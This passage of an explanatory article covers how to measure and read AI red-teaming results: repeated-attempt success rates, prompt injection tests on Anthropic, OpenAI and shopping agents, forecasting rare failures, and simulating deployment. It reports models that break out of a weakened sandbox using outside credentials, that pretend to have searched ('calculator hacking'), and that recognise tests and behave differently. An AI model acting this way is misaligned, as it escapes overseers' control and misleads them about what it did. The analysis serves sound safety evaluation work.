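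The filters therefore provide much of the protection in auto mode. Attackers broke 71 scenarios on Mythos 5 without safeguards but, as with Opus 5, none in auto mode. They broke one on Opus 4.8 in auto mode. If the true share for Opus 5 were also one in 129, a test of this size would find no successes more than a third of the time, so the difference between zero and one is no evidence that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 in this mode.

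By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with up to 2.3% of similar scenarios being broken within ten attempts. This limit is a poor guide to the success of more persistent attackers. A scenario in which each attempt has a 5% chance of success has a 60% chance of withstanding ten attempts, but would almost certainly be broken within 200. Even if all scenarios were equally hard, the 1,290 failures would be compatible with a success probability of up to 0.23% per attempt, and at that rate 200 attempts would break 37% of the scenarios.

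These limits also assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Anthropic describes the browser attacks as the work of professional red-teamers but does not say whether they could adapt them to auto mode. If they wrote the attacks for a model without auto mode, the result shows only that the filters stop attacks not designed to get past them. On the graphical interface, a stronger attacker raised the rate from zero to 78.6%, so a low rate in one test may not hold against stronger attacks.

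### Later models and other developers

The summary in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported, but warns that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, which a single average across all kinds of task would have hidden.

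Developers also report shares of scenarios for tests without an attacker. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic checked whether a model would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5.1 in 21%. With 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios, which could easily be chance, while Mythos 5.1 differs from each by more than 300. If Anthropic ran each scenario more than once and counted those with at least one escape, the shares would also depend on the number of runs.

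OpenAI instead reports average success rates per attempt in its updated system card for GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded about 0.05% of the time on Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna.

A rate of 3.77% per attempt is compatible with anything from 3.77% to 44% after 15 independent attempts, depending on how the successes are spread across scenarios, so these averages can't be converted into figures like those on the IPI benchmark. The order of the three models is also reversed, with Sol having the highest rate in OpenAI's indirect tests and the lowest after 15 attempts on the IPI benchmark. The two tests used different attacks and scenarios, which could explain the reversal. Successful attacks on Sol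 may also be concentrated in a few scenarios, which would give it a high average but a success rate that rises slowly with repeated attempts. Readers could check this if they had counts for each scenario.

VentureBeat compared the developers' cards in early 2026 and found no rates for repeated attempts in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 or Google's for Gemini 3. The 15-attempt figure for Meta's Muse Spark quoted above comes from Anthropic, a competitor. Two government institutes helped build the benchmark, which makes deliberate bias less likely, but Anthropic still chose which results to publish and which comparisons to highlight.

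### A worked report

CAISI recommends testing with multiple attempts wherever an attacker could repeat an attack, and says that this may give more realistic estimates of risk. It doesn't prescribe a number of attempts, and a fixed number would suit some systems badly. An attacker may be able to easily make thousands of attempts on a public chatbot but have only one chance to get a fraudulent email past a company's assistant. If testers report the success rate for each number of attempts up to the most they tested, readers can pick the number that matches their own situation.

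The example below shows what such a report could contain. The test and its results are invented.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | One user task paired with one malicious action; 100 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 400 |
| Attempt | A new attack text in a new session, with one response |
| Attacker | Automated, developed on 40 other scenarios with 30 hours of expert work |
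| System | The model with its standard filters; no account ever blocked |
| Budget | 100 attempts per scenario, fixed in advance |
| Stopping rule | None: testing continues after a success |
| Judge | A program flagged 310 responses, and two people confirmed 265; they found no missed successes in 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses |
| Success rate by number of attempts | 2.7% at 1, 10.6% at 10, 22.2% at 50, 30% at 100 |
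| Spread | 70 scenarios with no success, 15 with one, ten with five each and five with 40 each |
| 95% intervals, from resampling scenarios | About 1% to 4.5% at 1 attempt, 6% to 15% at 10, 21% to 39% at 100 |
| Attempts to first success | A quarter of scenarios broken by 67 attempts; half not reached by 100 |

Most published reports omit the spread of successes across scenarios, even though it affects what a developer would do next. Five scenarios account for 200 of the 265 successes. If the developer fixes those five, the success rate per attempt falls by three-quarters, from 2.7% to 0.65%, but attackers with 100 attempts can still break 25 scenarios, down from 30. The repair therefore looks much more effective when judged by the per-attempt rate than by the number of scenarios attackers can break.

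Because the testers continued after each success, they could apply the combinatorial estimator to the full record to calculate the middle of the curve. They could also distinguish a scenario that fails 40% of the time from one that failed once by luck.

The entry for the judge shows that the true success rate could be higher than reported, which readers could not tell from the rate alone. Finding no missed successes in 1,000 responses only limits their share to about 0.3%, so there could still be 29 among the 9,690 unflagged responses. In the worst case, each would be in a different scenario that now counts as unbroken, and the rate at 100 attempts would be 59% instead of 30%. The testers could narrow this range with the least reading by checking more unflagged responses from the 70 scenarios without a success, since a missed success elsewhere would not change the rate at 100 attempts.

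Safety concerns need not prevent developers from publishing the result of each attempt. A file that lists only the scenario number, attempt number and verdict for each attempt contains no attack text, but other researchers could use it to recalculate every rate and interval in the table. To check the verdicts, they would still need the attack texts or a trusted third party with access to them.

### Hours to the first success

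The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort for human experts, who may think for an hour before sending one message. The UK AI Security Institute has therefore also measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests. A defence that raises this time from minutes to hours makes attacks harder, even if the eventual success rate stays at 100%.

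Reports of the time to a first success need a rule for experts who never succeed. Suppose six experts each get up to ten hours, and four succeed after half an hour, two hours, four hours and nine hours. The average of those four times is 3.9 hours, but it leaves out the two experts who did not succeed within ten hours. The median for all six lies between four and nine hours. Dividing the four successes by the total of 35.5 hours worked gives one success per 8.9 hours, provided that the chance of success stays the same from hour to hour. Experts learn as they go and may run out of ideas, so it is safer to report each expert's time, including the two that ended without a success.

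The result also depends on what the experts know at the start. An expert who has the developer's documentation or a working attack on the previous model may need far less time than a newcomer. Later successes may also take less time than the first. Once an expert has found an attack that works on many requests, reusing it may take minutes, and anyone who obtains a copy can skip the search.

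## Whether a rate from repeated attempts can be read as a rate of harm

An ASR@100 of 30% does not mean that 30% of users, conversations or malicious plans end in harm. An estimate of harm must also account for how many people make such requests, how often they try, whether they use what they get, and how much damage follows.

### From successes to expected harm

For a group of people who behave alike,

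expected harm = M × S(k) × u × d,

where M is the number of people who try, k is the number of attempts each of them makes, S(k) is the chance of at least one success within those attempts, u is the chance that a person uses a success, and d is the average damage when they do. The damage should include only what the system adds. If the person could easily have found the same instructions in a library, d is close to zero.

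A red-team test estimates only S(k), and only if people's requests and attacks resemble those in the test. The figures developers publish for their models are estimates of this kind.

The other factors can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10,000 people a year try to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Of these, 9,900 try once and 100 make 100 attempts each. System A is the even system from earlier, with a 1% chance of success on every attempt. In system B, 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do.

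| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 1% | 5% |
| ASR@100 | 63% | 5% |
| Successful people among the 9,900 who try once | 99 | 495 |
| Successful people among the 100 who persist | 63 | 5 |
| All successful people | 162 | 500 |

If one in ten of the people who succeed uses the answer and does $1,000 of damage, the expected harm is about $16,000 on system A and $50,000 on system B. System A has nearly 13 times the ASR@100 but causes about a third of the harm. It would cause more harm than system B only if more than about 6% of the people persisted.

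The result also depends on who uses the answers. Suppose that 1% of the people who tried once and succeeded use the answers to cause harm, because most were just curious, but that 20% of the persistent people who succeeded do. System A then leads to about 14 harmful uses and system B to about six. The product therefore has to be calculated for each group and then added up, because multiplying overall averages would hide that the most persistent people may also be the most likely to cause harm.

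### Harm that happens once and harm that recurs

The formula counts each person at most once, which is right when a person's first success causes all the harm. Someone who has obtained dangerous instructions gains little from a second copy. If that person publishes them, later successes by other people also add little, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one attempt by anyone succeeds. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, that figure is 63% after a million attempts.

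Other harms recur, such as the money lost each time an agent pays a fraudulent invoice. The total loss depends on the expected number of successful attempts, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the per-attempt rate. The two invented agents below each work for 100 companies, each of which receives 200 fraudulent invoices.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an invoice succeeds | 0.5% at every company | 10% at five companies, zero at the others |
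| Expected wrong payments | 100 | 100 |
| Expected companies with at least one | 63 | 5 |

If each wrong payment costs $1,000, the expected loss is $100,000 with either agent. If a success instead leaks a company's customer list, a second leak from the same company does no further damage. Agent X would expose about 63 lists and agent Y only five. The right measure for comparing the agents is therefore the per-attempt rate for payments and the ever-positive share for leaks.

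Whether a harm recurs also depends on whether somebody notices it. If each company switches its agent off after the first wrong payment, the expected number of wrong payments falls to 63 for agent X and 5 for agent Y.

### Victims who may not notice

Some attacks on shopping agents are hard to notice because the agent still does what the user asked. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, a set of 264 test cases in a simulated online shop. StakeBench sorts attacks by whether they harm the user, a seller or the platform that runs the shop. In the main experiment, the attacker could change only what an ordinary seller or reviewer can, such as a product description or a review.

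Wang and colleagues ran each case three times on two agent programs, each combined with GPT-5 and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructions hidden in the shop's pages succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the program and model.

Attacks on users succeeded in about 50% of runs but disrupted the user's task in only 19%. So in at least 31% of runs, the attack succeeded and the user still got what they asked for. A user who only checked whether the order went through would miss these attacks, which could then continue. Attacks on sellers succeeded more often (57% to 60% of runs) and disrupted the user's task about twice as often.

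The harm can also depend on whose losses one counts. Wang and colleagues describe a review that steers the agent towards a certain product. The user may be content with the purchase, while a competing seller loses a sale and the platform's rankings become less trustworthy. In their tests, this steering worked in 71% to 79% of runs when the attacker's product was the type the user wanted, and in 28% to 31% when it was not. These attacks may therefore succeed most often when the user loses least, so a count of successes would overstate the harm to users and could miss most of the harm to sellers.

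StakeBench counts a leaked address and a distorted product rating as one success each, without weighing how severe the harm is. It also cannot show how often platforms are harmed in practice, because Wang and colleagues labelled every hidden attack on a user or seller as harming the platform too.

A low attack success rate may reflect an agent's incompetence. In one experiment, an attack succeeded in 71% of runs when the agent started from the shop's home page and in 97% when it started at the malicious text. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to runs in which the agent failed before it reached the attack. If they are right, an agent that gets better at shopping could cause more harm without becoming easier to fool.

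### Test requests that are not harmful

A successful attempt causes no harm if the request was harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined this problem in the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 attacks. The set has ten requests for each of 16 kinds of content that AI companies' policies forbid. Even without an attack, the models answered 31% to 52% of the requests, and 80% to 94% in some categories. One of the "adult content" requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Answering either would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

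Chouldechova and colleagues also compared the ten requests about "political activities" with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. They concluded that answering one request would clearly violate the policy, answering two would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model could therefore answer nine of the ten, a success rate of 90%, without clearly violating the policy. In the sample answers that Chu and colleagues provided, Meta's Llama 3 refused the clearly forbidden request.

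Many of the borderline requests are questions about whether the model can do something, not requests to do it. In response to one about writing campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 answered yes and requested details. It also seems to have treated the campaign as a marketing campaign, because the request did not contain the word "political". Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took them as a sign that attacks worked despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

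Their own verdicts are also debatable. The policy also forbade "facilitating" political campaigning, so a strict reader might count general advice on how to run a campaign as forbidden. But even if all seven borderline requests counted, two of the ten would still not belong in the set.

Harmless requests distort success rates most when there are few attempts. Suppose a set of 100 requests contains 20 harmless ones that a model always answers and 80 harmful ones that each have a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. The measured ASR is 20.1% after one attempt and 27.6% after 100. For the harmful requests alone, it is 0.1% after one attempt and 9.5% after 100. The measured rate is therefore about 200 times too high at one attempt and three times too high at 100. The curve also looks much flatter than it should, so a reader could conclude that repeated attempts hardly help an attacker.

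Developers' own tests can include requests that their policies allow. On OpenAI's test for hateful content, the share of acceptable responses fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI attributes the lower score to requests to translate text that contained forbidden content, and its policies allow such translation. This is the developer's own explanation, but it is plausible, and a reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that the model had become more hateful.

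### What a success can prove

Feng and colleagues, like CAISI, favour repeated attempts as a more realistic measure of risk than a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues, however, doubt that many published success rates support any conclusion about safety.

These positions concern different steps in the argument. Estimating harm from S(k) also requires knowing whether the requests are harmful, whether they resemble what attackers ask for, and how many attackers persist. In the example of systems A and B, the one-attempt rates ranked the systems correctly as long as everyone who obtained an answer was equally likely to use it.

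Feng and colleagues describe their fitted parameters as properties of the chosen requests under a particular attack and judge, and warn that both the parameters and the predictions may change with other requests. A predicted ASR@1,000 is therefore not a fixed property of a model.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red teaming itself. They note that testers often use it as an "existence proof", to show that a failure can happen rather than to estimate how often it does. If a developer claims that a filter blocks every request for a certain kind of weapon, one confirmed case of a request getting past it in 10,000 attempts refutes the claim. The tester doesn't need a representative set of requests or a fixed number of attempts, and an expert can check the single response by hand. More attempts help here because they make a rare failure easier to find.

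Proof that a system can fail may be enough reason to repair it if the possible damage is severe. But it doesn't help a developer decide which of 50 known failures to repair first, since that depends on how often each occurs and how much damage it does.

### Forecasting the riskiest queries

Most test sets contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while popular AI services answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test what would happen with many more queries. Their item is a query with fixed wording, and p is the chance that one response to it shows the dangerous behaviour.

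A small test can miss the queries that matter most. Suppose one query in 10,000 has p = 50% and all the others have p = 0. A test with 1,000 queries then has a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, however many responses the testers collect for each query. A million queries would include about 100 dangerous ones.

Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how the highest values of p grow with the number of queries. They measure p for each test query and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Under extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given high score should fall roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

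Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the riskiest query by the same factor. For example, suppose only the top 1% of queries have a p above one in a million, and only the top 0.1% have a p above one in 100,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 5, so the factor is 5/6. Two more tenfold increases take it to 4.17 and then 3.47. The riskiest query among 10,000 should therefore have a p of about one in 15,000, and the riskiest among 100,000 a p of about one in 3,000.

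Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast the highest p among all the queries and the share of queries with p above a given threshold. They also forecast the chance of at least one dangerous response when every query gets one response, which is the relevant figure when a single success is enough to cause the harm.

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The test compared forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries with measurements on 10,000 to 90,000 others, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training. The forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

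The remaining forecasts could be far off. Jones and colleagues report an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was too low in 72% of cases and had a larger average error. Forecasts of the chance of at least one dangerous response, made from 1,000 test queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

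To save computing power, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular dangerous sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues collected 100 to 500 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted a response as dangerous if it contained a certain keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%. This test did not measure harm either, because a response can contain the keyword without giving instructions that work.

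The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the same language model wrote both. In practice, attackers change their queries in response to the model, and users find new purposes for it. Jones and colleagues suggest getting realistic queries from past conversations or a small trial release, but they did not test how accurate the forecasts remain when the queries change, or check forecasts for more than 1,000 times as many queries as in the test.

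The forecast shows how the risk grows with the number of attempts, but a developer would also have to estimate from real traffic how many of a service's queries belong to the distribution in question. If the forecast is about attempts to obtain a chemical weapon, only those attempts count, even if the service also receives a billion ordinary queries a day.

### Failures in real traffic

If testers take their requests from real conversations, the failure rate already reflects what people ask and how often they repeat a request. Multiplying that rate by the total number of responses gives the expected number of failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report such rates for several OpenAI models. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations without user names and used another model to check whether each response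 broke the rules.

The table compares the results for GPT-5.4 with those from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test built from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.

| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in real traffic | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
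| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor converts the test rates into rates in real traffic. On the test, failures involving violence were more than twice as common as those involving sexual content, but in traffic they were only an eighth as common. Two other categories had no failures on the test but some in traffic.

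OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the test is deliberately difficult and that its error rates do not represent average traffic. In its card for the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI similarly writes that results on prompts designed to produce forbidden images don't show how often people send such prompts.

A rate of 63.4 per 100,000 is only 0.06%, but at that rate a service that gives 100 million responses a day would produce about 63,000 daily failures. The rate doesn't measure how much harm those failures do, since a mild insult and a serious threat could each count as one failure.

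Most of the failures counted in the lowest rates may also be judging errors. A false positive rate of one in 20,000 would produce five apparent failures per 100,000 responses, more than the total for extremism. Williams and colleagues say OpenAI had validated the judges, but that the judges may be imperfect.

The conversations don't represent all use of OpenAI's models either. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, programs that connect directly to the models, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who automate thousands of attempts would probably connect through a program, so these rates describe ordinary chat users better than persistent attackers.

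Tests with challenging prompts did not reliably show whether failures became more or less common from one model to the next. In 13 cases, the failure rate for a category in real traffic rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the tests showed the correct direction in only seven. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, for example, the rate of failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the test but fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 in traffic.

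Real rates are normally available only after a model's release. To estimate them earlier, Williams and colleagues took conversations with the previous model, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. This simulation gave the right direction in 12 of the same 13 cases. They suggest that it also avoids another weakness of ordinary tests, that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. When they asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary test runs as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

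The predicted rates were less accurate than the predicted directions of change. For GPT-5.4, the largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2, but it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

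Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to roughly estimate which failures are common, at least for chatbots.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original task. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate those files and services for coding tasks by OpenAI's staff. Given enough background information, it produced imitations that another model could tell from real runs no better than chance. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6 Astra that it used a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare the model's behaviour with that of GPT-5.6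 Sol.

Even a very large sample of ordinary traffic can miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues propose oversampling conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling. This would still miss failures that depend on a new model's abilities that nobody could use in the old conversations. They recommend continuing to run tests designed to provoke failures to find these.
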